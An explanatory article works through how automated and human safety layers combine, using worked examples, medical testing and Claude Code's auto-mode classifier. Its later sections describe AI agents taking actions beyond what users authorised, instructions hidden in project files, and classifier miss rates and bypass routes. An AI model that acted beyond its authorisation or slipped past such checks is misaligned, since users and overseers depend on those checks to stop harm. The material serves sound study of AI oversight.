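# How automated and human safety layers combine, and when per-stage error rates mislead about total failures

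## What a chain of safety layers is and how its failures are counted

A chain of safety layers is a series of checks, some automated and some human, meant to stop a fault from causing harm. Hospitals, power stations, chemical plants and aircraft all depend on such chains, and in many of them a machine deals with routine trouble while a person handles the rest. On an airliner, for example, the autopilot corrects most departures from the intended height, heading and speed. When it meets conditions it cannot handle, it disconnects with a warning and the pilots take over.

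Suppose an airline keeps records from before and after it fits such a system. (These figures are invented, and far too high for real aviation, to keep the arithmetic easy.) Before, the pilots handled every deviation and failed on 5 in 100. Afterwards they handle only the deviations that the autopilot leaves to them, and they fail on 20 in 100 of those. If the autopilot leaves them 15 of every 100 deviations, 3 in 100 now end in an accident, a fall of two-fifths. A manager who looked only at the pilots' record would wrongly conclude that safety had become four times worse. Harder cases, duller skills or both could explain the pilots' higher failure rate, but the total is the same whatever the cause.

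### Terms

An *anomaly* is an event that will cause harm unless something stops or resolves it. A *layer*, or stage, is one automated or human check in the chain. It *misses* an anomaly when it fails to stop or resolve the event, and it raises a *false alarm* when it stops or flags a harmless one.

In the airliner, the automation acts first and hands some cases to a person. In other chains, either layer can stop an event, or both must agree. Automation that acts first can resolve an anomaly, pass it to a person, or close it wrongly. A wrong closing is a *silent error*, because the case looks settled and no person ever sees it. For example, an alarm filter makes a silent error when it discards a real engine fault as sensor noise.

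### One thousand anomalies

Suppose a person and an automated system each handle the same 1,000 anomalies alone. The person misses 50, which gives a *solo miss rate* of 5%. The automation leaves 110 unresolved, so its solo miss rate is 11%. On this test, the automation is much weaker than the person.

When the automation works ahead of the person, it passes on 100 of the 110 anomalies it cannot resolve and wrongly closes the other 10. The person misses 20 of the 100, which is a *conditional miss rate* of 20%. This rate is the share a layer misses among the cases that earlier layers let reach it. It can be very different from the solo miss rate of 5%, because the two rates are calculated over different sets of cases. The chain misses 30 anomalies, 10 through silent errors and 20 through the person, so the *total failure rate* is 3%.

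The *joint miss rate* is the share of anomalies that every layer misses. In the separate tests, these are the anomalies that appear on both lists of misses. Suppose the person, tested alone, missed the same 20 of the passed-on cases and also 2 of the 10 that the automation wrongly closed. Both layers then miss 22 anomalies, or 2.2%. The total failure rate is higher because it also includes the 8 silent errors that the person would have caught if shown them. As long as people perform as they did when tested alone, a handover chain's total failure rate can't be lower than its joint miss rate, and every silent error that a person could have caught widens the gap.

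False alarms need a separate count because they come from harmless events. Suppose there are 9,000 harmless events in addition to the 1,000 anomalies, and the automation flags 360 of the harmless ones to the person, a false alarm rate of 4%. The person now receives 460 cases, 78% of which are harmless. The person's 20 misses are 20% of the 100 real anomalies among those cases, but an organisation that divided the misses by all 460 cases would report an error rate of 4.3%, which is lower than the unaided person's 5%.

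| Rate | Count | Out of | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's solo miss rate | 50 | 1,000 anomalies | 5% |
| Automation's solo miss rate | 110 | 1,000 anomalies | 11% |
| Share passed on (p) | 100 | 1,000 anomalies | 10% |
| Silent errors (s) | 10 | 1,000 anomalies | 1% |
| Wrong closings among all closings | 10 | 900 anomalies closed by automation | 1.1% |
| Person's conditional miss rate (q) | 20 | 100 passed-on anomalies | 20% |
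| Joint miss rate | 22 | 1,000 anomalies | 2.2% |
| Total failure rate (T) | 30 | 1,000 anomalies | 3% |
| False alarm rate | 360 | 9,000 harmless events | 4% |

### The total failure rate as a formula

An anomaly can get past a handover chain by only two routes. Either the automation closes it wrongly, or the automation passes it on and the person fails. No anomaly takes both routes, so their shares add up:

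**T = s + p·q**

The total failure rate, T, is the share of anomalies that automation wrongly closes, plus the share it passes on multiplied by the human failure rate on those cases. With the numbers above, T = 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.03.

Even a flawless person cannot bring T below s, which is 1% here. The human failure rate q is multiplied by p, so a high q adds little to T when few cases reach the person. Without the automation, s is 0, p is 1, and T is the unaided person's failure rate of 5%. Automation therefore lowers T as long as s + p·q is below 5%. In the example, the chain does better than the person alone until q reaches 40%.

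T is a share of anomalies, not a count of accidents, and new equipment can introduce new faults. If the automation doubled the number of anomalies from 1,000 to 2,000, a total failure rate of 3% would mean 60 failures, compared with the 50 that the unaided person let through.

### Reason's barriers

The best-known picture of such chains comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error*, an article for the *British Medical Journal*, Reason (2000) divided the defences of high-technology systems into three kinds: engineered defences, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns; people, such as surgeons, pilots and control room operators; and procedures and administrative controls. He compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice does not normally lead to harm, because a hazard must usually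 pass through holes in many slices that line up for a moment.

Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions, such as understaffing or an untrustworthy alarm, arise from the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and managers, and can lie dormant for years.

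The image took more than a decade to reach this form. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to an evening in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. The planes came from the nuclear industry's idea of defence in depth, the practice of placing several protections one behind another. Rob Lee proposed the cheese in the early 1990s, and Reason used it in a simplified version of his model for medical readers, who knew less about human factors than people in aviation or nuclear power. In April 2000 the safety expert Ronald Westrum told a United States advisory committee on blood safety that he had watched six conference speakers in a row show the diagram, according to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*.

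Reason wanted investigators to ask how and why the defences failed, not who blundered. The thousand anomalies support this approach. Investigators who asked only who handled each case last would blame the person for 20 of the 30 failures, and might never notice that the same person had let through 50 when working alone.

His picture is qualitative and fits a handover chain only loosely. In the cheese, a hazard has to pass through a hole in every slice, but a silent error only has to get past the automation, because a case the automation has closed never reaches the human. The picture also leaves open how the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes them as opening and closing at random, with harm when they happen to align. But latent conditions such as understaffing could weaken several layers at once, which suggests that the alignment is less accidental.

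Reason also thought that adding defences has drawbacks. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he hypothesised in 1988 that a more complex system can contain more latent conditions, which he then called "resident pathogens", but that a simpler system with poorer defences is more vulnerable than a complex one with better defences. The formula shows the same trade-off. A new automated layer adds its own errors to s, and is worth having if it lowers p·q by more than it raises s.

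### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had looked at the human end of the chain well before this. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. It begins with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove him. Bainbridge saw two ironies in that attitude. The first is that designers make errors too, and those errors can be a major source of operating trouble. She noted that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them because they were hard to interpret. The second is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves him the tasks that the designer "cannot think how to automate". The operator may be left with an arbitrary collection of jobs for which nobody has planned any support.

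That claim is about which cases reach people. Bainbridge separately claimed that automation can make the difficult parts of people's work harder by taking away the easy parts. Operators who no longer control a process by hand lose practice and their feel for its current state, and then have to take over when something has gone wrong. Both claims predict a high q, so a high q alone doesn't distinguish between them.

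She also explained why silent errors tend to go unnoticed. The plant's owners installed the automation because it does the job better than the operator, who must now watch it for wrong closings. If the computer considers more dimensions than a person can, and works faster, nobody can verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can at most judge whether they look acceptable. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so no trend appears until the process is beyond control.

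Her remedy for hidden faults was to make automatic systems fail obviously. In the notation, an obvious failure moves a case from s to p. Ten silent errors are ten failures, but if the automation passed those ten cases to a person who failed on 20% of them, there would be only two.

### A weaker overseer and a worse system

"The autopilot problem" is one name for the worry about people who oversee automation, and it is the title of a chapter by Armstrong, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) in an Oxford report on the systemic risk of modelling. An online exchange about it shows how easily a claim about the overseer turns into a claim about the whole system.

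According to the opening post, people who oversee automation often perform worse than they did before it arrived, for three reasons. If the automation seems flawless, they grow complacent and stop making basic checks. They also lose skill through lack of practice. And when the automation does fail, they know little about the situation they suddenly have to handle. The writer was also thinking of artificial intelligence, and warned against control schemes that rely on a human overseer never making mistakes. The writer adds that less efficient automation can help, since an overseer whose system fails 10% of the time will watch it closely and understand it.

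One commenter called the complacency and the lost skill beneficial, because they free attention for things that machines cannot yet do. The same commenter predicted that people would blame automated cars for individual deaths even while the cars killed fewer people per mile than human drivers. Another, more careful commenter agreed that people lose the skills they need to take over, but saw this as at most a reason not to automate where the expected gains are small, not as a general argument against automation.

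The formula supports that reply if s stays the same. Suppose better automation cuts p from 10% to 1%, and the overseer becomes so rusty that they fail on every case that still reaches them. T is then 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or 2%, which is below the original chain's 3%, so a higher q alone cannot undo an improvement of that size. But complacency can also raise s, and the formula does not limit by how much. An attentive overseer may catch some of the cases the automation wrongly closes, while a complacent one will let them through, so errors that somebody used to notice can become silent.

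Other commenters discussed a practice from factory inspection and airport screening, in which managers plant artificial defects to keep inspectors alert. One had heard that proofreaders perform best at about two errors a page. Another doubted that such a page would end up cleaner than one that started with an average of a quarter of an error. That doubt is justified, because a proofreader who catches 90% of two errors leaves 0.2 on the page on average, while one who catches only half of a quarter of an error leaves 0.125. Planted errors avoid this problem only because the organisation can mark them in advance and remove them afterwards.

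In the sharpest comment on the post, a reader asked whether total success had actually fallen as automation improved. The reader noted that only the cruise control example compared automation plus an overseer with people working alone. The others described failures of the pairing, and people working alone fail too. The only answer in the thread cited the recent financial crisis, loosely counting automatic pricing from equations as automation, but that example made no such comparison. Bainbridge had cited better evidence, with mixed results. In a study that A. R. Ephrath reported in 1980, a system performed worse with computer aid because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Ephrath and L. R. Young found in 1981 that manual control gave better overall results with a single control loop, while the autopilot gave better results in the more complex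 setting of a cockpit simulator. These studies measured how well people and machines controlled a process, not how many accidents occurred.

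## How error rates combine under three arrangements of layers

In the example of 1,000 anomalies, the automation and the person together let 3% through. That rate depends on how the work passes between them as well as on how good each one is. The same pair would miss 2.2% if either could stop any event, and 13.8% if both had to agree to stop it.

As before, the automation alone misses 110 anomalies and the person alone misses 50, including 22 that both miss. Of the 9,000 harmless events, the automation queries 360 with the person. Suppose it also stops 90 others outright. The person, working alone, would wrongly stop 180 of the 9,000, including 20 of the 90 the automation stops and 60 of the 360 it queries. People are still assumed to perform as they did when tested alone.

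### Backup: either layer can stop the event

In a backup arrangement, the second layer checks everything that the first has not stopped. An anomaly causes harm only if both layers miss it, so the total is the joint miss rate:

**backup misses = first layer's solo miss rate × second layer's miss rate on what the first missed**

With the automation first, 110 anomalies reach the person, who misses 22 of them, or 20%. The total miss rate is 0.11 × 0.20 = 0.022. With the person first, 50 anomalies reach the automation, which misses 22 of them, or 44%, and the total is again 0.05 × 0.44 = 0.022. The order doesn't affect the total, but it greatly changes the second layer's apparent miss rate.

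Multiplying the two solo rates instead gives 0.11 × 0.05, or 0.55%, a quarter of the true figure. Multiplication works only if the person does no worse on the anomalies the automation misses than on others. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) make this assumption for the main formulas in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. They explain that it simplifies the mathematics, and that manufacturers do not usually report how far the errors of different tests depend on each other.

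False alarms accumulate because either layer can raise one. The automation stops 90 harmless events and the person stops another 160, for a total of 250, or 2.8%, which is more than either layer produces alone.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) shows both effects in the records of 1,309 people with symptoms who had each taken the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected 9 of the 10 cancers and wrongly flagged 129 of the 1,299 people without cancer. If doctors had investigated everyone with at least one positive result, false alarms would have risen from 129 (9.9%) to 177 (13.6%). They would still have found only 9 cancers, because the second test missed the same one. If the two tests had erred independently, the pair would have detected 99% of cancers. Ten cancers are too few to tell whether repeating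 the test helps (the 95% interval for detection runs from 60% to 98%), but the rise in false alarms is based on a far larger group.

### Confirmation: both layers must agree

In a confirmation arrangement, the second layer checks only what the first has flagged, and nothing stops unless both flag it. An anomaly now has two ways through. The first layer can miss it, or the first can catch it and the second can let it go:

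**confirmation misses = first layer's solo miss rate + (share the first flags × second layer's miss rate on those)**

The automation flags 890 anomalies, and the person releases 28 of them, or 3.1%. The total miss rate is 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.031 = 0.138. False alarms fall to the 20 harmless events that both layers would stop, or 0.2%.

The same person now has three miss rates: 5% alone, 20% on the anomalies that the automation missed and 3.1% on those it caught. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medicine. When two tests tend to err on the same patients, the second detects a larger share of the real cases among the first test's positives than among its negatives.

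The backup's 22 misses and the confirmation chain's 138 add up to 160, as do the two solo counts, 110 and 50. These sums are always equal, so if the solo counts stay fixed, each additional anomaly that both layers miss adds one failure to the backup and removes one from the confirmation chain. Whatever the overlap, a backup can't miss more than its better layer alone, here 5%, and a confirmation chain can't miss less than its worse layer alone, here 11%.

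The stool tests follow the same rule. If doctors had required two positive results, they would have found 8 of the 10 cancers and wrongly investigated 63 people instead of 177.

Doctors accept the extra misses where false alarms are expensive, and they can limit those misses by choosing the right test to go first. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, gives HIV testing as the best-known case, in which a highly sensitive test usually comes first to pick up nearly everyone who might carry the infection, and a highly specific one then rules out the false positives. The second test can be slow or costly because few people need it.

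### Handover: the first layer decides the clear cases

A handover misses a fraction T = s + p·q of all anomalies, which is 3% in the example. Fanshawe and colleagues list a similar arrangement for medical tests, called "believe the extreme", in which only patients with an indeterminate first result take the second test.

False alarms follow a matching formula. The automation stops 90 harmless events outright and passes on 360, of which the next layer stops 60. The chain therefore wrongly stops 150 harmless events, a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

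| Arrangement | Anomalies missed (of 1,000) | Harmless events stopped (of 9,000) | Events the person must check (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation alone | 110 (11%) | 90 (1%) | 0 |
| Person alone | 50 (5%) | 180 (2%) | 10,000 |
| Backup, automation first | 22 (2.2%) | 250 (2.8%) | 9,020 |
| Handover | 30 (3%) | 150 (1.7%) | 460 |
| Confirmation, automation first | 138 (13.8%) | 20 (0.2%) | 980 |

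The last column helps explain why handovers are attractive. The backup catches 8 more anomalies, but only because the person looks at almost everything, including thousands of harmless events that the automation has already let pass. Even if checking took no time or effort, the backup would be better only where one missed anomaly does more damage than 12.5 wrongful stops. A person who has to look at 9,020 events may also be less accurate than the solo test suggests.

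The confirmation chain misses so many anomalies because it counts a "not sure" from the automation as a "no". The 100 anomalies that the automation would have passed on in a handover therefore get through. There are 16 possible rules for combining two yes-or-no results into one. Böttcher and colleagues report that only "both", "either" and relying on a single test are efficient, meaning that no other rule does better on one kind of error without doing worse on the other. The handover is not one of the 16 because its first layer can also return "not sure".

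### A confirmation chain in use

In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic published error rates for a confirmation chain in Claude Code, its programming assistant that can run commands on a user's computer. Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes a mode in which an AI classifier decides instead. Here the anomaly is a dangerous action, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep, and a false alarm is blocking a harmless one.

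The classifier works in two stages. Stage one gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Stage two runs only if stage one flags the action, and it reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning. The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

Anthropic published the rates after stage one and after both stages. They also imply how stage two performs on the cases that reach it, which the last column adds:

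| Test set | After stage one | After both stages | Stage two's conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from staff use | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms | 4.7% false alarms |
| 52 real dangerous actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed | 11% missed |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed | 4.0% missed |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, stage one flags 850 and stage two still blocks 40 of those, so stage two's false alarm rate is 40 out of 850, or 4.7%. Stage one catches 93.4% of the real dangerous actions, but stage two adds 10.4 percentage points to the total miss rate, so it releases 10.4 of every 93.4 dangerous actions it reviews, or 11%.

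Stage two removes about 95% of stage one's false alarms, but it also lets through about a ninth of the dangerous actions that stage one caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic does not report. Among 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, adding stage two would let through about one more dangerous action and prevent roughly 800 needless blocks. If either stage could block on its own, the system would miss at most 6.6% of the real dangerous actions but block at least 8.5% of the harmless ones.

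The miss rates are much less certain than the false alarm rates. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about 9 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 11% for stage two is five or six actions, so anything between about 5% and 24% would be plausible. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic does not explain it.

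More cases of the same kind would narrow those intervals but would not remove the selection bias. Anthropic drew the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or the danger was discovered afterwards. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

An independent test produced far worse figures. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. The team judged 253 actions that changed something. The system missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and the false alarm rate among the actions the classifier examined was 31.9%. The team attributes the gap to a different workload and does not claim to contradict Anthropic's 17%.

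Their results also show that some actions bypass the confirmation chain. Fixed rules decide which actions the classifier sees, and they let the assistant edit files inside the user's project without any check. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% bypassed the classifier in this way. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did examine. The formula T = s + p·q applies here too, with the classifier in place of the person. The published miss rates, 70.3% for the classifier and 81% overall, imply that about 36% of the unauthorised actions never reached the classifier (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.703 = 0.81). Even a perfect classifier would not have stopped those actions on this workload.

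Anthropic calls the 17% a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all permission requests, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. Careful reviewers may be rare. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a trial in which the classifier caught 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands and paid testers caught 143.

### When work stops and waits for a person

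Besides the two outcomes covered so far, a chain can halt the work until a person decides what to do. In Claude Code, a block normally sends the assistant back to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the assistant and asks the user to step in. If the program is running unattended, the system ends the job instead.

A halt of this kind is a *stall*. It extends Bainbridge's idea of obvious failure, since the automation both reports a problem and stops. Suppose the handover chain halted on 8 of the 10 anomalies that it now closes wrongly. It would then have 22 failures and 8 stalls. An organisation that counted every unresolved anomaly as a failure would count 30 both before and after the change, although 8 failures that nobody would have noticed had become cases waiting for a decision.

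Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, work out this trade for software that AI agents write in several steps, with automated checkers after each step. They separate silent failures, in which a defect reaches the finished product unnoticed, from stalls. (A silent failure is broader than a silent error, because it includes defects that every later check has also missed.) For each step, the model gives:

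**silent failures = d × v**

**stalls = d × (1 − v) × r**

Here d is the chance that the agent introduces a defect, v is the chance that all the checkers miss it, and r is the chance that attempts to repair a detected defect fail. The checkers are backups for one another, since a defect gets past them only if they all miss it.

In the paper's illustration, d is 10%, r is 10%, and each of three checkers misses 20% of defects. The checkers are AI models that share some blind spots, so the calculation treats them as a single checker 30% of the time and as independent otherwise. That gives v = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2³, or about 6.6%. Over five steps, silent failures come to at most 3.3% and stalls to at most 4.7%.

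Without enforced checks, the modelled failure rate is 45%, because errors in one step also corrupt the next, and all of these failures are silent. With enforced checks, the overall rate would be 8%, five to six times lower, while silent failures alone would fall nearly fourteenfold. The comparison favours the checkers because it assumes that an agent without enforced checks never catches its own defects.

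The combined rate can hide the improvement completely. Suppose repairs failed 90% of the time instead of 10%. Silent failures would stay at 3.3%, but stalls would rise to about 42%, for a combined rate of 45%, the same as with no checks. Prifti and colleagues point out that automated benchmarks that mark a stall as a failure measure only this sum. A gate that halts work can therefore never raise the score, and it lowers the score whenever it halts a task the agent would have completed correctly.

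These figures don't include good work that is wrongly stopped, and strict rules cause many of these stoppages. The same team simulated three checkers that were right only half the time. When all three had to approve, 1.6% of the bad work got through, but the checkers also refused 87.6% of the good work. When one approval was enough, 10.5% of the bad work got through and the checkers refused 52.5% of the good work. Refusals of good work stayed high because a serious objection from any one checker halts the work under every rule. For the same reason, in a simulation with five checkers, a single faulty one stopped all work by objecting to everything.

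These results come from a model and simulations, and the team leaves it to future research to determine how valuable such gates are in everyday use. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report measurements, though from a benchmark. They gave a coding agent 682 tasks in which the obvious way to carry out a reasonable request, or instructions hidden in the project's files, could lead to harm. They ran the tasks with and without a gate called Caper, which tries out each command in a sealed environment, has an AI model judge the effects, and undoes the command if the verdict is unfavourable.

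| Outcome | No gate | With Caper |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 19.7% | 6.7% |
| Completed safely | 57.4% | 48.6% |
| Declined, or paused to ask the user | 9.1% | 19.1% |
| None of these | 13.8% | 25.6% |

Harm fell by two-thirds, but the share of tasks that the agent did not complete safely rose from 42.6% to 51.4%. A manager who tracked only that share would conclude that the gate had made things worse. The gate did leave more work unfinished, and more of the increase came from tasks that ended without harm, completion or a question to the user than from tasks that paused to ask the user. The increase may be smaller on ordinary work, since these tasks were chosen for their dangers. In a second benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that Caper blocked only 1% of harmless tasks that looked identical to dangerous ones.

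How much harm a stall does also depends on whether the work can wait. A halted code change can usually wait until somebody reads it, but when an autopilot disconnects in flight, the pilots have to take over at once.

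## Why people fail more often on the cases automation passes on

When automation acts first, it usually resolves the cases people also find easy. The cases it leaves are harder on average, so people fail on a larger share of them even if they handle every kind of case as well as before. Fatigue and lost practice can raise that share further.

For example, an organisation might face 1,000 anomalies, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. People working without automation resolve 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, leaving 95 unresolved. The organisation then installs an automated system that acts first. It resolves 95% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones, makes no silent errors, and passes the other 125 to people.

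| | Anomalies | People alone fail on | Automation passes on | People then fail on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 45 (5%) | 45 | 2.25 (5%) |
| Hard | 100 | 50 (50%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 95 (9.5%) | 125 | 42.25 (33.8%) |

(The fractions are averages over many batches of 1,000.)

People now resolve 66.2% of the cases they receive, down from 90.5%, although total failures have fallen from 95 to about 42. They still fail on 5% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. Their resolution rate fell because hard cases now make up 64% of their work, up from 10%.

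### The general formula

Real cases vary in difficulty by degrees. For any case x, let a(x) be the chance that automation passes it on and b(x) the chance that a person fails on it. Let E denote the average over all anomalies. Then E[a] is p, the share passed on, and E[b] is T0, the total failure rate before automation.

If a person's chance of failing on a given case is the same whether or not automation has passed it on, the chance of both events is a(x) times b(x). The average of that product, E[ab], is the share of all anomalies that reach people and get past them. Dividing it by the share that reach people gives their failure rate:

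**q = E[ab] / E[a] = E[b] + Cov(a,b) / E[a]**

The second expression follows from the definition of covariance, Cov(a,b) = E[ab] − E[a] × E[b].

E[b] is the rate at which people would fail if automation passed on cases at random, which is 9.5% in the example. Cov(a,b) is positive when automation tends to pass on cases that people tend to fail on, and negative when it tends to pass on cases they find easy. E[a] is the share of cases that reach people, so dividing by it means the same covariance changes q more when fewer cases reach them. In the example, the covariance is 0.04225 − 0.125 × 0.095, or 0.0304. Dividing it by 0.125 gives 24.3 percentage points, and adding that to 9.5% gives a q of 33.8%.

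The same identity is well known in evolutionary biology. In *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) used it to calculate how a gene's frequency changes between generations when some parents leave more offspring than others. He noted that it also applies to selection unrelated to genes. If students' chances of passing a course vary with their IQ, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between those who start the course and those who complete it, even though no student's IQ has changed.

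The formula also implies that automation with no silent errors cannot raise the total while people's skill stays the same, however high q is. Without silent errors, T is p·q, which equals E[ab]. Since the probability a(x) can't exceed 1, E[ab] can't exceed E[b], which is the total without automation.

If automation made no errors, total failures would fall by the number people would have had on the cases it now resolves. In the example, that is 5% of 855 easy cases and half of 20 hard ones, or 52.75 failures. Each silent error adds one failure back, so the chain does worse than people alone if automation wrongly closes 53 or more of the 875 cases it keeps, about 6%.

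### Automation that passes on the easy cases

Automation can also lower people's failure rate. A different system that resolved 80 of the 100 hard cases but only 100 of the 900 easy ones would pass on 820 cases, 800 of them easy. People would fail on 40 of the easy cases and 10 of the hard ones, so q would be 6.1%, below the 9.5% failure rate of people working alone.

Judged by q alone, this system looks far better than the original (6.1% against 33.8%), but it lets 50 anomalies through instead of 42. Its automation is still very useful given that it resolves only 180 cases in 1,000. It prevents 45 failures, while the original system resolves 875 cases to prevent 53, because people would have resolved most of those 875 anyway.

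Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled breast cancer screening in which a computer tool marks suspicious features on X-rays for a human reader. The reader examines every X-ray, not only those the tool passes on, but the number of cancers the pair misses still depends on whether the same cancers are hard for both to detect. The researchers argued that a tool that was especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful, even if it did much worse on most others.

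They illustrated this with invented but realistic failure rates, assuming that 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult. They then considered two alternative improvements to the tool, one cutting its misses on easy cancers to a tenth and the other doing the same for difficult cancers. The tool's own miss rates below follow from their figures.

| Version of the tool | Cancers the tool misses | Cancers the reader misses when using it |
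|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Improved on easy cancers | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Improved on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 17.1% |

The version of the tool that misses fewer cancers on its own is the less useful one. In the model, readers miss 18% of easy cancers when the tool fails and 14% when it works, so improving the tool on easy cancers hardly changes the result. They miss 90% of difficult cancers when the tool fails and 40% when it works.

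The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of cases, even when the reader and the tool stay the same. If difficult cancers made up 20% of cases, as they might in a clinical trial, the original pair would miss 23.5% instead of 18.9%. Strigini and colleagues conclude that predicting how such a pair will perform requires separate failure rates for each class of case, not just averages.

### The break-even failure rate

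Since harder cases can push q up while the total falls, a useful question is how high q could go before the automation stopped being worthwhile. Setting s + p·q equal to T0 and solving for q gives the break-even rate:

**q\* = (T0 − s) / p**

In the example, T0 is 9.5%, s is 0 and p is 12.5%, so q\* is 76%. People fail on 33.8% of the cases passed on to them. To lose the whole gain, they would have to fail on all 80 hard cases and 15 of the 45 easy ones.

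Silent errors lower the break-even rate. If automation wrongly closed 1% of all anomalies and still passed on 12.5%, the break-even rate would be 68%. When p is smaller than T0 − s, q\* is above 100%, so automation would reduce total failures even if people failed on every case it passed on.

The calculation needs a T0 for the anomalies the chain faces now. A rate from ten years ago may describe a different mix of faults, and comparing it with today's total would bring back the problem q\* is meant to avoid.

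### A test on 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published counts from the trial that compared paid testers with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. We can use these counts to calculate the size of this effect in real people.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

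People's total of 143 blocked commands includes 6 that the classifier allowed, and the classifier's 937 include 800 that people approved. These counts determine the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In a backup arrangement, the classifier would act first and a human reviewer would check every command it allowed. The reviewer would receive 116 of the dangerous commands and block 6 of them, or 5.2%, compared with 13.6% when reviewing the full set. The reviewer's block rate would fall by more than half, but the number of dangerous commands getting through would also fall, from 910 to 110.

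The testers made their decisions without the classifier, so it can't have made them complacent or reduced their practice. The drop from 13.6% to 5.2% comes entirely from which commands remain.

People working alone miss 86.4% of the commands, and the covariance term in the formula adds 8.4 points, which brings q to 94.8%. The covariance is only 0.009, but the formula divides it by the share of commands that reach the person, 11%, which makes it about nine times larger. If the person went first, the same covariance would raise the classifier's miss rate by only about one point, from 11.0% to 12.1%.

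The break-even rate here is 0.864 divided by 0.110, or about 780%. Even a person who approved everything would leave the chain with only 116 misses. This also means the person adds very little as a backup. They block six more commands, but have to answer a prompt for every command the classifier allows.

People blocked only six of the 116 commands, and the 95% interval for that 5.2% rate runs from about 2% to 11%. If people's misses were unrelated to the automation's, they would have blocked about 16. If each command is a separate test, chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than 1 in 100 studies. But Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few, and those were especially deceptive, that could explain the whole result.

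The evidence is also limited because Anthropic was studying its own product, and the joint table is calculated from its counts, not measured on a working chain. The testers might have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation, or less careful because none of their own work was at risk. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the results are a poor guide to ambiguous ones. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rates for the same sessions. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

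The study also contains a second fall to about 5%, which may reflect a real change in people. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but the classifier can't, because it didn't choose which commands people saw. However, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved commands quickly from the start, and Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

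Anthropic's figures from everyday use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. It may be right, but people would also approve 97% of commands if they read every one and 97% were harmless. The controlled study is better evidence of inattention because all the commands counted in it were dangerous.

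A comparison of real sessions has a similar weakness. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users may choose manual approval because their work is riskier, and Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

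### Separating harder cases from declining skill

In practice, automation can change the case mix and people's abilities at the same time. Price gave a fuller equation for selection in which the individuals also change, and its extra term separates the two effects. If Δb(x) is the change in a person's chance of failing on case x, then:

**q = E[b] + Cov(a,b) / E[a] + E[a·Δb] / E[a]**

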